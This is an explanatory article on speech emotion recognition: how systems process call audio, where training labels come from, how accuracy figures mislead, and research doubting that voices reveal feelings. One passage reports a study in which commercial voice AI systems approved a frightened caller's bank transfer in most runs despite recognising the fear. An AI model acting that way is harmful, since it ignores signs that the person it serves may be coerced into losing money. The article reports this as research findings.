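# Speech emotion recognition in call screening, lie detection and clinical settings: claims, accuracy and risks

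## What is speech emotion recognition and how does it work?

Speech emotion recognition is software that assigns a speaker an emotion, or a score for one, based on the sound of their voice. Call centres use it to score customers and staff. Insurers, police forces and prisons buy related voice analysis in the hope of detecting deception, and health services buy it to screen for depression and stress.

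Suppose a man phones his bank to move money to a new account. He raises his voice at the security questions, hesitates before naming the payee, and later answers in a flat tone with long gaps between words. Call-centre software might report anger from his raised voice, lie-detection software might report deception from the hesitation or from a tremor that a listener would miss, and health-screening software might report signs of depression from the flat tone and the gaps. A vendor can make more than one of these claims for the same software. Phonexia's *Emotion Recognition*, the 2026 documentation of a commercial system, lists both call-centre monitoring and the early detection of depression among the typical uses of a model whose only outputs are angry, sad, happy and neutral.

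These products all take speech audio as input and share most of their processing steps. They differ mainly in what their developers trained them to predict.

### From the phone call to a list of numbers

The bank's software never receives the man's full voice. Traditional telephony carries only the frequencies between about 300 Hz and 3.4 kHz, which is enough to follow the words. Many phone systems also use companding, in which equipment at the sending end compresses loud sounds more than quiet ones and equipment at the receiving end reverses this. Lech, Stolar and colleagues (2020) measured how such changes affect accuracy in *Real-Time Speech Emotion Recognition Using a Pre-trained Image Classification Network*. Their model reached 82% accuracy at telling apart seven emotions in German sentences performed by actors. Removing everything above 4 kHz lowered accuracy by about 3.3%, companding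 lowered it by 3.8%, and the two together lowered it by about 7%. They trained the model separately for each sampling rate, so a vendor that trains on studio recordings and then runs the model on phone calls could lose more accuracy.

Call centres typically store recordings in compressed files. According to *Call2Instruct* (2026), which describes a pipeline for processing such recordings, the usual preparation is to convert every file to one format and sampling rate, reduce background noise, and cut irrelevant stretches such as the automated menu.

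Next the software has to separate the customer from the agent. This is easy if the phone system records each of them on a separate channel. Otherwise, the software needs diarization, which means working out who spoke when. *DiariZen Explained* (2026) describes an open-source system that cuts a 30-second recording into ten overlapping chunks, marks which speakers are active in each, and converts each speaker's share of a chunk into 256 numbers that characterise the voice. It then groups similar sets of numbers together as one person. The software must still identify which person is the customer. The insurance-fraud pipeline in *Dialogue to Detection* (2026) assumes by default that the agent speaks first, and uses scripted greetings and key phrases where that assumption fails. A mistake at this step attributes the agent's voice to the customer. If the software doesn't separate the speakers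 at all, a call between an angry customer and a soothing agent may show no clear emotion. According to Phonexia, a recording with several speakers gets an average emotion for all of them, and a recording in which the mood shifts gets an average over time.

The software can now measure the voice. Eyben, Scherer and colleagues (2016), in *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS) for Voice Research*, set out the assumption behind most such measurements: emotion changes the arousal of the nervous system and the tension of the muscles, this changes how a person produces speech, and the sound wave carries traces of the change. They proposed a standard set of 18 basic measurements to replace the thousands then in use. Most systems built on hand-chosen features draw on some version of the following:

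- Pitch: how fast the vocal folds vibrate, and how much that rate varies.
- Loudness: an estimate of how intense the voice sounds to a human ear.
- Speaking rate and pauses: how quickly the words come and how long the silences last.
- Voice quality: small irregularities between one vibration of the vocal folds and the next. Jitter is variation in their length and shimmer is variation in their height.
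- Spectrum: how the energy spreads over low and high frequencies. One common measure compares the energy between 50 Hz and 1 kHz with the energy between 1 and 5 kHz.

A phone line damages some of these more than others. A line that carries nothing above 3.4 kHz cuts off part of the upper band in that last comparison. In Call Centre Helper's *Does Emotion Detection Really Exist?*, a 2010 panel discussion, one contributor warned that audio compression makes jitter and shimmer very difficult to detect.

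Software takes these measurements many times a second and then summarises them. In *Spectral Bandwidth Effects on Emotion Classification and Representation* (2026), for example, the program measures the energy in 64 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window, which it moves along the recording 10 milliseconds at a time. It then calculates seven statistics for each band, such as the mean and the spread, so a spoken sentence becomes a list of 448 numbers.

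### From the numbers to an emotion

The older systems feed such a list to a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which combinations of numbers go with which emotion. For years developers improved their results by adding features, sometimes more than 6,000 of them. Eyben and colleagues suspected that these classifiers were partly memorising their small training sets. Large feature sets did better on new clips from the same collection of recordings but worse on clips from a different one, and anyone who buys a finished product will use it on recordings from outside the training collection.

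Since about 2020 most researchers have let the model find its own features. They start with a speech model such as wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech, typically by filling in masked stretches of sound. They then add a small output layer and train it, often together with the rest of the model, on clips labelled with emotions. Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025), in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, compared 43 audio models from those 15 years and found diminishing returns, with a plateau after pretrained models arrived. They also note that pretrained models were much better at judging how pleasant or unpleasant a speaker's state is, and that later work traced this improvement to the models picking up the words, so a system that takes in only sound can still rely partly on what the person says.

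Audio language models are chatbots that accept sound as well as text, so a developer can ask one in plain English which emotion a clip contains. The answer depends heavily on how the developer words the question. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of the question on two open models, using 35 datasets. On 11 of those datasets, changing the wording moved one model's score by more than 20 points out of 100.

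In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) staged a call much like the one at the bank. A synthetic voice authorised a transfer of $8,400, sometimes calmly and sometimes in audible fear, and a live voice system played the bank officer. Fear in such a call can mean that somebody is coercing the customer. The four commercial systems approved the frightened caller's transfer in 19 of 20 runs, although three of the four usually identified the fear when asked about it directly. When the researchers told the systems not to act on the words alone if the voice signalled distress or coercion, the systems sent 15 of 20 frightened calls to a human for review. The runs were few and the voices artificial, but the experiment distinguishes classifying an emotion on request from taking it into account in a decision, two abilities that a sales demonstration can easily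 conflate.

Speech emotion recognition models output either a category, usually with a probability for each option, or a position on scales. The two most important scales are arousal, which runs from calm to active, and valence, which runs from negative to positive. Some systems add dominance, from weak to strong. Pitch and loudness track arousal fairly consistently, according to the studies that Eyben and colleagues reviewed, whereas the cues to valence are subtler and lie in the shape of the spectrum and the rhythm of speech. A loud, fast caller is therefore easy to place on the arousal scale, but the sound alone may not show whether he is angry or delighted, since both emotions have high arousal and differ in valence.

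Whether a model rates emotion on scales or sorts it into categories affects what a user sees. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, synthesised the same requests in a neutral and a mildly frustrated voice. A model that uses scales gave the frustrated version a higher arousal score in 76% of pairs. Another model, which uses categories, ranked "neutral" first for 82% of the frustrated clips, so a supervisor who saw only the top category would have seen no sign of frustration in most of them.

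### Where the right answers come from

Developers label each training recording with the answer the model should give, and the model learns to reproduce those labels. They then test it on other recordings labelled in the same way. A model that is "90% accurate" therefore matches the labels 90% of the time, and the labels come from very different sources.

The cheapest way to get labelled recordings is to hire actors. In RAVDESS, a widely used collection, 24 actors speak two bland sentences (one is "Kids are talking by the door") in eight emotions, and each recording is labelled with the emotion the actor was told to portray. Of the 35 datasets in *VoxEmo*, 28 consist of acted speech, and most of those use the actors' instructions as labels. *VoxEmo* classes the other seven as recordings "in the wild", although one consists of acted scenes from the sitcom *Friends*.

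Naturalistic speech has no script specifying the emotion, so researchers ask listeners to label it. The largest such collection, MSP-Podcast, contains clips from English-language podcasts. At least five people rate each clip for arousal, valence and dominance on scales from 1 to 7, and the label is the average. They also choose an emotion category, on which they often disagree. If one of five listeners votes for neutral, two for anger and two for sadness, there is no single right answer. Zhang and colleagues keep the split as proportions (0.2, 0.4 and 0.4) for part of their evaluation. More commonly, researchers discard such clips, as *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) did. The system is then tested only on clips about which people mostly agree, but a call centre can't filter its calls this way.

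Lie detection research needs a record of which statements were truthful. In a laboratory, researchers can create one by telling some participants to lie and others to be honest. With real suspects or claimants, they depend on a later confession, a drug test or other outside evidence, which exists for only some cases. The label in lie detection records whether the statement was truthful, not how the speaker sounded to listeners.

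For depression, the label is usually a questionnaire score or a clinician's diagnosis. A common questionnaire is the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about the previous two weeks. Researchers often count a score of 10 or more as depression. A model trained on PHQ-9 scores is trained to predict, from a minute or so of speech, how someone would answer those questions.

None of these labels directly measures what the speaker feels at that moment, and how closely they match that feeling is a separate question.

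### Sentiment, identity and stress

Sentiment analysis classifies the words of a text or transcript as positive, negative or neutral, and ignores the sound. Such a program labels "Great, thanks a lot" positive even if the customer says it angrily. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) measures this kind of mismatch between words and voice. It scores the words with a dictionary of emotional ratings and the voice with a speech model, both on scales of valence, arousal and dominance, and calculates the distance between the two scores. The greater the mismatch, the more likely audio language models were to name the wrong emotion when they had both sound and transcript. This held for acted, conversational and spontaneous speech.

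People in the industry often use the two terms interchangeably, according to *Interest Mounts for Emotion Detection*, an article in the trade magazine Speech Technology. In it, Daniel Ziv, a vice president at the call-centre software company Verint, calls detection from sound alone "very inaccurate", because a crying baby or a noisy bus can be mistaken for anger. He prefers to rely on the words, with some acoustic evidence added. Verint sells text analytics, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but the combination he describes is common. The supervisor sees one score, computed from both the transcript and the audio, without knowing how much each contributed.

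Speaker identification uses a voiceprint, a mathematical template of a person's voice, to identify who is talking. It requires different models from emotion recognition. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), systems built specifically for matching speakers beat general audio language models at that task. The same call may go through both kinds of analysis. The pipeline in *Dialogue to Detection* takes the customer's separated speech, computes a numerical description of the voice and searches for similar voices. Even ordinary diarization produces similar numerical descriptions as an intermediate step.

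Voice stress analysis refers to methods said to detect stress in the voice and, from that, deception. This requires two inferences, from sound to stress and from stress to lying. A truthful person who is afraid of losing money could be correctly identified as stressed and then wrongly judged to be lying. The Israeli company Nemesysco sells the same technology, Layered Voice Analysis, under several names to investigators, insurers and call centres. A contributor to the 2010 Call Centre Helper panel recalled that vendors had once promoted emotion detection as a tool against fraudulent insurance claims, but added that it was no replacement for a lie detector.

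### Reading an accuracy figure

The invented results below are for 1,000 calls, of which 900 are neutral and 100 angry. They compare a program that always answers "neutral", one that tosses a coin, and a working detector that catches 70 of the angry calls but also flags 180 neutral ones as angry.

| Program | Accuracy | Sensitivity to anger | Specificity | Unweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
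| Always "neutral" | 90% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Working detector | 79% | 70% | 80% | 75% |

Accuracy is the share of all calls that the program gets right. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of angry calls that it flags. Specificity is the share of calls without anger that it does not flag. The useless program has the highest accuracy because nearly all the calls are neutral. To prevent this, researchers calculate recall for each emotion and take the plain average, so that rare emotions count as much as common ones. This unweighted average recall has been the standard measure in the field since a public competition in 2009. In papers, "weighted accuracy" usually means ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column.

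Chance level is the score you would get by guessing on the same test, and it depends on how you guess. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested models on sarcastic and ironic clips with ten possible answers. Random guesses would be right 10% of the time, but always giving the most frequent emotion would be right 39% of the time. Working from sound alone, the five audio models scored between 35.8% and 38.5%, far above random guessing but slightly below always choosing the most frequent emotion.

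Phonexia warns that accuracy can mislead when one emotion dominates, and tells customers that most recordings will be classified as neutral because most speech is neutral. On its own Czech dataset, it reports that the system correctly identified 87% of happy recordings, 82% of neutral, 68% of angry and 54% of sad. The unweighted average of these recall figures is 73%, against a chance level of 25%. Recall doesn't measure how many of the callers flagged as angry really are angry, which also depends on how common anger is among the calls.

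## Does the voice show what a person feels?

Strong emotion changes how a voice sounds, and listeners can often name the emotion an actor is portraying. Inferring an ordinary speaker's feelings from their voice is much harder, because people raise, flatten and control their voices for many reasons.

### How a feeling reaches the voice

To speak, a person pushes air from the lungs through the larynx, where it makes the vocal folds vibrate, and then shapes the sound with the throat, tongue and lips. Emotion can alter every stage. Fear prepares the body to run by making the heart work harder and the lungs exchange more oxygen. Anger tightens the muscles of the larynx and raises the air pressure below the vocal folds, which changes the timbre of the voice. *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance* (Juslin and Laukka, 2003) traces the general idea to the philosopher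 Herbert Spencer, who wrote in 1857 that "feeling is a stimulus to muscular action".

The psychologist Klaus Scherer, who co-wrote the standard set of voice measurements described above, turned this idea into detailed predictions in the 1980s. In his theory, a person runs through a series of quick checks on whatever has just happened: whether it is new, whether it is pleasant, whether it helps or hinders their goals, whether they can cope with it, and whether it fits their standards. Each answer affects both the muscles that produce the voice and the autonomic nervous system, which controls things like saliva. Suppose the bank blocks the man's transfer. If he thinks he can get the decision reversed, his voice should differ from that of a caller who thinks the money is lost, even though both received the same bad news.

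Scherer also draws on research on other animals. Many species express bodily arousal in their calls, often with similar acoustic patterns, and he sees a remnant of this in human exclamations such as "ouch" and "yuck".

However, humans have far more control over their voices than other animals do. Scherer therefore distinguishes "push" effects, which come from changes in the body, from "pull" effects, which come from social demands. An agent who has just taken an abusive call may have a tense larynx (push) and a duty to sound cheerful to the next customer (pull). Vocal expression typically combines the two, according to Juslin and Laukka, and a recording contains only the combined result.

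### How well listeners recognise emotion

Juslin and Laukka collected 104 studies of emotion in the voice. In a typical experiment, a speaker says the same short sentence several times, portraying a different emotion each time, and listeners choose the emotion from a list. The lists varied in length, so Juslin and Laukka converted the results of 39 studies to a common scale, on which guessing scores 0.50 and perfect recognition 1.00.

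| Emotion portrayed | Speaker and listener from the same culture | From different cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Sadness | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Fear | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Happiness | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Tenderness | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Overall | 0.90 | 0.84 |

These scores look higher than the equivalent percentages of correct answers. A score of 0.89 corresponds to about 70% correct in a test with five options, where guessing would get 20%. The cross-cultural column is also based on much less evidence. It covers seven studies with 71 speakers, with only one study for tenderness.

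Of the 104 studies, 87% used portrayals, in which speakers expressed an emotion the experimenter had requested. Only 12 used natural speech, mainly recordings of frightened people in aviation accidents. In most of this research, a correct answer therefore means that the listener named the requested emotion, whether or not the speaker felt it. Some researchers may also have discarded weak portrayals before the test, but few reported how many they discarded. Juslin and Laukka still found that listeners recognised natural expressions well above chance. Accuracy tended to be lower than for portrayals, but the difference was not statistically significant once they allowed for other differences between the studies.

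An earlier study left open how closely posed expressions resemble natural ones. In a 2018 follow-up, Juslin, Harmat and Laukka reported that listeners' bodily arousal differs between spontaneous and posed vocal emotions.

Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, analysed 6,902 clips from an Italian collection. In each clip, one of 431 speakers portrayed one of seven emotional states, including neutrality. Five listeners judged each clip. An individual listener named the requested emotion 66% of the time, while the most common of the five answers matched it 79% of the time. The match was best for neutral speech (92%) and worst for fear (67%).

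When more listeners agreed on an emotion, it was more likely to be the one the speaker had been asked to express. All five listeners chose the same emotion for about a quarter of the clips, and their choice matched the request every time. When the leading emotion had only two votes and no other emotion tied with it, it matched less than half the time. Poor recordings explain little of the disagreement, since agreement barely improved when the researchers removed the judgements that listeners had flagged for bad audio.

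### Why arousal is easier to hear than valence

Arousal affects the voice fairly directly, by changing breathing and muscle tension. The pleasantness of a feeling affects it less directly. A smile changes the shape of the mouth and therefore the sound of the voice, but people can be pleased without smiling, and they also smile for other reasons.

The measurements Juslin and Laukka compiled fit this. Both anger and happiness usually make speech faster and louder and add energy at high frequencies. Sadness and tenderness do the reverse, so a quiet, slow voice is as ambiguous as a loud, fast one. Listeners' mistakes follow the same pattern, with sadness often confused with tenderness but seldom with happiness.

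Fear doesn't fit neatly into either group. Some studies found it loud and others found it quiet, perhaps because some speakers portrayed panic and others mild worry. This might also explain why listeners in Giordano and colleagues' study mixed up fear and sadness more than any other pair.

Words often make valence clear when the sound does not. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast clips and measured how well their output agreed with listeners' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For arousal in podcasts, a model using sound scored 0.65, while two models using transcripts scored about 0.32. For valence in a collection of spoken monologues, transcripts gave better results than sound, with scores of up to 0.64 compared with 0.42.

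### From the expression back to the feeling

All of this concerns what people hear in a voice. Concluding that the speaker is angry is a further step, which *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) calls reverse inference. This inference depends on the share of shouting people who are angry, which can differ from the share of angry people who shout.

Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on faces, and they set four tests for an expression that is supposed to reveal an emotion. Applied to a raised voice and anger, they come out as follows:

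- Reliability: do people raise their voices when they are angry, clearly more often than chance would predict?
- Specificity: do they raise their voices mainly when angry, and not also when afraid, excited or hard of hearing?
- Generalisability: does the pattern hold outside the laboratory, and in other cultures?
- Validity: was the speaker really angry, given that nobody can observe the feeling directly?

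"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" (2019) concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough to diagnose an emotion from the face. It also found that researchers almost never test validity, meaning whether the person actually feels the emotion. These findings may not hold for voices, since the face and the larynx work differently, but the same questions apply, and the listener studies mostly don't answer them. Listeners who recognize anger when an actor shouts on request know what anger is supposed to sound like, but their answers don't show how often angry people shout.

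Even researchers who believe in distinct emotional expressions accept part of this criticism. Dacher Keltner and colleagues have argued that there are more than 20 such expressions. But Barrett and colleagues quote Keltner and Daniel Cordaro as writing that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between any set of facial movements or vocal cues and every experience of an emotion.

Comparing listeners' ratings with speakers' own reports is a more direct test. El-Tawil and colleagues used 273 monologues, averaging about two minutes, whose speakers rated their own arousal and valence immediately afterwards. Other people rated the same recordings in short segments. The two sets of ratings agreed modestly on valence (0.30) but not at all on arousal (−0.04), although arousal is the quality listeners can hear best.

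The ratings may differ because speakers compare their state with their own normal state, while strangers compare the voice with other people's voices. A habitually lively talker would then sound aroused to strangers. The test is also imperfect because a single rating has to cover two minutes of changing speech, and people can misjudge their feelings or decline to admit them. Agreement was much higher in a second collection, IEMOCAP, at 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence. But those speakers were acting, and they rated themselves later while watching their own recordings, which put them in nearly the same position as an outside observer.

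The gap between what people feel and what others perceive also appears in writing. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared participants' reports of their own emotions during written customer-service exchanges with the labels outsiders gave the same messages. Agreement was poor, averaging 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Juslin and Laukka noted that speakers vary widely in how well they can portray an emotion, and that listeners vary too, though less. Damage to the vocal folds can make a voice rough regardless of what the speaker feels. *Affect Models Have Weak Generalizability to Atypical Speech* (2025) finds that emotion models perform poorly on such voices.

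### Kang's critique and the replies to it

In his 2023 paper *On the Praxes and Politics of AI Speech Emotion Recognition*, Edward Kang, a media scholar at New York University, questions the emotion labels used to train these systems. He summarised the argument in an interview, NYU Steinhardt's *Alexa, Am I Happy?* (2023). Scientists have not agreed whether an emotion is a private experience, a bodily response, a pattern in the brain, or some combination, but developers must give every training clip a definite label. They have traditionally taken these labels from actors' performances, and Kang calls the results "caricatures". In his view, a few people's ideas of how anger should sound become the standard for judging everyone else, including autistic people, who may express emotion differently. He recommends leaving emotion recognition out of consumer products, or at most offering it as an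 optional amusement.

Parts of this are hard to dispute. *An engineering view on emotions and speech* (2023), written from the developers' side, also lists the subjectivity of emotion and the difficulty of getting reliable labels among the field's obstacles. But the lack of an agreed definition doesn't make every measurement arbitrary. The cross-cultural results are the best evidence that vocal expression is not mere convention. If each culture had invented its own code, foreign listeners should have done little better than guess, but they did much better. *Cross-cultural similarities and differences*, a handbook chapter on music and speech, also concludes that tone of voice can convey emotion to someone who doesn't understand the words. These studies support the claim that people share expectations about emotional voices. They provide less evidence about undirected speech, and two of the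 weakest results in Juslin and Laukka's review came from cross-cultural tests with natural expressions.

The objection that these systems learn from actors is partly out of date, because some developers now train on naturalistic speech. But most datasets still contain acted or "pseudo-acted" speech, according to *Switchboard-Affect* (Romana, Narain and colleagues, 2025), which puts podcasts in the second group because their speakers may exaggerate or otherwise adjust what they express. In *Unrequited Emotions* (2026), Wong, Talat and colleagues surveyed the field to see whether researchers' stated aims matched their data, and they judge that earlier critiques have not had enough influence. For instance, a 2023 article in their survey gives call screening as one of its motivations but uses EMO-DB and SAVEE, two collections of acted speech.

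El-Tawil and colleagues found that outsiders' labels do help to predict what speakers report when a passage concerns something that matters personally to the speaker. For these passages, the agreement between predicted and self-reported valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. In the monologues, it was close to zero for passages of little personal significance. This suggests that people show more of what they feel when they care about the subject, as a customer with a serious complaint presumably does. The result offers limited support for reading emotion from sound, because the best predictions came from a language model that read the transcripts, and the same model had also judged which passages were significant.

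### One raised voice, four causes

Suppose the man who phoned his bank raises his voice at the security questions. He may be angry. He may also be speaking up because he is on a noisy street, or because the line is bad and he assumes the agent can barely hear him, just as he can barely hear her. Or he may always talk loudly, perhaps because he grew up in a loud family or has lost some hearing. In all but the first case, he could be content.

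An invented example shows how this affects the inference. Of 1,000 callers, 50 are angry, and 40 of those raise their voices. Another 110 callers raise their voices without being angry, 50 because of street noise, 30 because of a bad line and 30 from habit. A raised voice then meets the reliability test, since 80% of angry callers have one. It also looks fairly specific, because 88% of the callers who aren't angry speak normally. But only 40 of the 150 callers with raised voices, or 27%, are angry. The software would also miss the ten angry callers who keep their voices down.

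A human listener can often tell from the context why someone is speaking loudly. Traffic in the background, for example, would explain it. Software may lose that clue if an earlier step has removed the background noise, or it could mistake the traffic for part of the voice. If the caller is speaking loudly because of a bad line, the best evidence may be the words "Can you hear me?", which a system that ignores words will miss. The customer's voice may be clear in the recording because the fault may affect only the agent's voice on its way to the customer.

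Habit is harder to detect from a single call, even for a human, because the listener needs a baseline for how this man normally sounds. Juslin and Laukka found that researchers disagree about which baseline to use even in a laboratory. Some compare an emotional voice with a neutral one, and others compare it with the average of all the emotions in the study. A company could compare the man with his earlier calls, but it would have to store them and link them to him. If he was annoyed on those calls too, the baseline would include his annoyance.

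### What a model learns from listeners' votes

Suppose five listeners label short clips of the four raised voices without knowing the context, and most of them vote "anger" for each clip. A model that labels every clip "anger" would score 100% against these labels but be right about the man's feelings in only one of the four cases. More recordings or a larger model wouldn't correct this, because the model is trained to agree with the listeners.

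In their Italian clips, Giordano and colleagues found that the models mostly confused the same pairs of emotions that human listeners did. When they trained models on all five votes instead of only the winning answer, the models' probabilities matched the spread of votes more closely, but the top-ranked emotion hardly changed. Such a model can indicate that listeners would disagree about a clip, which a single label does not show.

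The emotion labels also depend on who rates the voices. *Achieving Fair Speech Emotion Recognition via Perceptual Fairness* treats raters' biased perceptions as a source of unfairness in the finished model, and proposes a system that lets users switch between male and female raters' perceptions. Switching could change the label given to a voice even though the speaker's feelings are the same.

For some purposes, listeners' votes are the right target. A manager who wants to know whether an agent sounds friendly to customers doesn't need to know what the agent feels. A model trained on these votes can support the claim that most listeners would call a customer's voice angry, but concluding that the customer is angry requires evidence from the customer.

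Recordings suitable for training models on speakers' own reports are scarce. El-Tawil and colleagues knew of only two audio collections in which speakers had rated themselves on scales such as arousal and valence. They trained their sound model further on the self-reports from one of them, the acted IEMOCAP conversations, and tested it on the natural monologues in the other. Its agreement with the speakers' own valence ratings fell from 0.26 to 0.04.

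## How accurate are the models on real speech?

Nearly all published tests score models against listeners' votes or the emotion an actor set out to portray, which is an easier target than the speaker's own report. Scores still range from about 30% to over 90%, and much of that range comes from the choice of recordings. In a study of mismatches between words and voice, Jing and Laban tested OpenAI's GPT-audio on two collections with the same instructions. It named the right emotion for 91% of scripted sentences in one collection, but for only 54% of lines from the sitcom *Friends* in the other.

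Researchers at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi found the same spread in *Speech emotion recognition in conversations using artificial intelligence* (2025), which reviews 51 studies and pools results from 27 of them. Performance varied so much between the 27 that an average would be a poor guide to any one product. The reviewers also raised concerns about bias, the quality of reporting, and how far the people who labelled the recordings agreed. According to Khalifa University's *Mapping the Emotional Landscape of Speech with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the studies date from 2010 to 2023 and most used acted or scripted speech, which can inflate scores.

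### What the test sets contain

The table compares five collections. The last consists of real calls to an IT help desk. *Performance Gaps in Acted and Naturalistic Speech* (Kawaoto, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used these calls to test models trained on acted speech and podcasts. The neutral shares for IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast come from that paper's training data, which includes only four emotions. The speaker count for MSP-Podcast covers its training set and comes from *MATER* (2025), which describes an entry to a competition on that collection.

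| Collection | Speech | Speakers | Emotion classes | Neutral share | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE'05 | Scripted sentences | 43 | 6 | None | The script |
| IEMOCAP | Acted dialogues | 10 | 4 as used here | 19% | Listeners' votes |
| MSP-Podcast | Podcasts | 2,112 | 8 | 55% | At least five listeners |
| Switchboard-Affect | Phone calls between strangers | Up to 543 | 10 | Largest class | Six listeners |
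| Service-desk calls | Customers asking for IT help | Six calls | 4 | 95% | One labeller, checked by another |

Each column affects the score. The more classes there are, the less likely a guess is to be right. If a large share of the clips are neutral, a model can reach high accuracy while missing every emotion, as the always-"neutral" program did in the earlier example. If labellers disagree, even a model that perfectly predicted one listener's labels would often be marked wrong.

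Romana and colleagues show how much trained listeners disagree about ordinary phone speech. The calls come from Switchboard, an older collection in which a computer paired strangers and asked them to discuss a topic such as taxes or public education. The researchers trained 35 people with definitions and sample recordings, and the 29 who passed a test labelled 10,000 segments. Their agreement on the main emotion was 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were about whether a segment was emotional, or were between similar emotions such as anger and contempt. The labels produced a winning emotion for 67% of segments.

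The other third don't count towards the models' scores on emotion categories. MSP-Podcast also excludes clips without agreement from its test set, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025).

### The same voice in training and test

A model can also score well because it was trained on other clips of the test speakers. Suppose a collection holds clips of ten speakers. For five of them, 80% of the clips are labelled angry and 20% neutral, and for the other five the shares are reversed. A developer shuffles all the clips and sets some aside for testing. A model that can recognise the ten voices but not anger can score 80% by giving each speaker's usual label. On ten new speakers it would score about 50%, which is no better than chance.

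In a typical acted collection, every actor performs every emotion about equally often, so this shortcut doesn't work. But the model can still learn that one actor plays anger as a hoarse whisper, and then recognise that whisper in the test. With only ten actors, that could be a large part of what it learns. A call centre hears from new customers every day, so a buyer needs the score for speakers who weren't in the training data. To measure that, researchers have to put all of a speaker's clips in either the training set or the test set, as the speech technology conference Interspeech did in its 2025 competition.

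Repeated sentences can also make scores misleading. eNTERFACE'05 uses a fixed set of scripted sentences, each written to express a particular emotion. Jing and Laban trained a simple program on the transcripts alone, and it scored a perfect 1.00 on eNTERFACE'05, against 0.27 on *Friends*. A high score on such a collection may therefore come entirely from the words.

### From actors to a service desk

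Kawaoto and colleagues at the US contractor Leidos wanted to know whether methods that work well on actors' speech would also identify angry customers. They trained two pretrained speech models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, to distinguish anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech. They used 4,470 clips from IEMOCAP, 4,470 from MSP-Podcast, and a third set of podcast clips chosen to match IEMOCAP's mix of emotions. Each test set had 1,061 clips.

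The table gives the results for wav2vec 2.0 with ordinary training and no transcript. Guessing would give an unweighted accuracy of 25%. F1 combines recall, the share of angry clips that the model labels "angry", with precision, the share of its "angry" labels that are correct. It is twice their product divided by their sum, so a recall of 20% and a precision of 37% give an F1 of 26.

| Trained on | Tested on | Unweighted accuracy | F1 for anger |
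|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Actors | 74% | 78 |
| Podcasts | Podcasts | 39% | 26 |
| Actors | Podcasts | 41% | 19 |
| Balanced podcasts | Balanced podcasts | 47% | 54 |
| Actors | Balanced podcasts | 38% | 42 |

The score fell by about 35 points when the test speech came from podcasts instead of actors. Training on exaggerated performances is the usual explanation, but it can't be the main reason, because a model trained on podcasts did no better on the ordinary mix of podcasts than one trained on actors (second and third rows). The scarcity of emotional clips explains some of the loss, since balancing the classes raised the score to 47%. The most likely cause of the remaining 27-point gap is that people on podcasts express emotion less distinctly than actors do. In plots of the acoustic features, anger and sadness formed loose clusters in IEMOCAP and almost none in the podcasts.

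They also tried two ways of continuing the model's pretraining before training it to recognize emotions. The better one raised the score to 78% on actors but only to 42% on podcasts. Adding the transcript seemed to help much more, raising the podcast model's score from 39% to 58%. But F1 averaged over the four emotions rose only from 38 to 44, because the model combining audio and transcript did best on the common emotions, and its F1 for sadness was still 17.

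The service-desk test was harder still. Six recorded calls yielded 298 utterances, of which 283 were neutral, eight happy and seven angry. The model trained only on actors classified all seven angry utterances as happy, along with 222 of the neutral ones. The model trained on podcasts classified all seven angry utterances as neutral and got 277 of the neutral ones right. Another version, with extra pretraining on actors, got every neutral utterance right but missed every angry one. Its overall accuracy was still high, because 95% of the utterances were neutral.

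Seven angry utterances are too few to estimate how often a detector catches anger. One that catches a third of angry utterances would still miss all seven about 6% of the time. Kawaoto and colleagues call the work a pilot and warn that it may not generalise. A few of their other versions labelled some of the angry utterances correctly, but most of those raised false alarms elsewhere or mislabelled much of the neutral speech.

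### Anger on the phone

Anger is also the weak point in larger tests of phone speech. Romana and colleagues ran four emotion classifiers on their Switchboard segments. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, identified 33% of the angry segments. Two models trained on podcasts identified about 9% each, and one trained on IEMOCAP's recordings of actors identified none. The three models that covered all eight emotions had F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.39, averaged across those emotions.

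Yet the same models recognised happiness and sadness better on these calls than on podcasts. Romana and colleagues suspect that people show these feelings more openly to a stranger on the phone, and show more anger when they have an audience. If so, no single figure for the accuracy lost on real speech would hold across emotions or settings. It is also unclear how well the models would do with customers, who have more reason to be angry with a company than two strangers have with each other.

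In *Real-Time Mitigation of Negative Emotion in Customer Care Calls*, Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani (2026) tested a system on the speech of real customers talking to an automated agent. The system classifies each utterance as negative (angry, frustrated or dissatisfied) or not, using only the audio of that utterance. For comparison, they trained text models on automatic transcripts of the same calls.

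In a random sample, fewer than 1% of calls contained clear negative emotion, so the researchers searched for calls in which the automated agent had misunderstood the customer. Experts labelled each utterance after hearing the call up to that point. The test set has 566 negative utterances and 1,030 others, so a program that always answered "not negative" would be 65% accurate.

| System | Input | Accuracy | Sensitivity to negative emotion | Specificity |
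|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Transcript | 70% | 39% | 86% |
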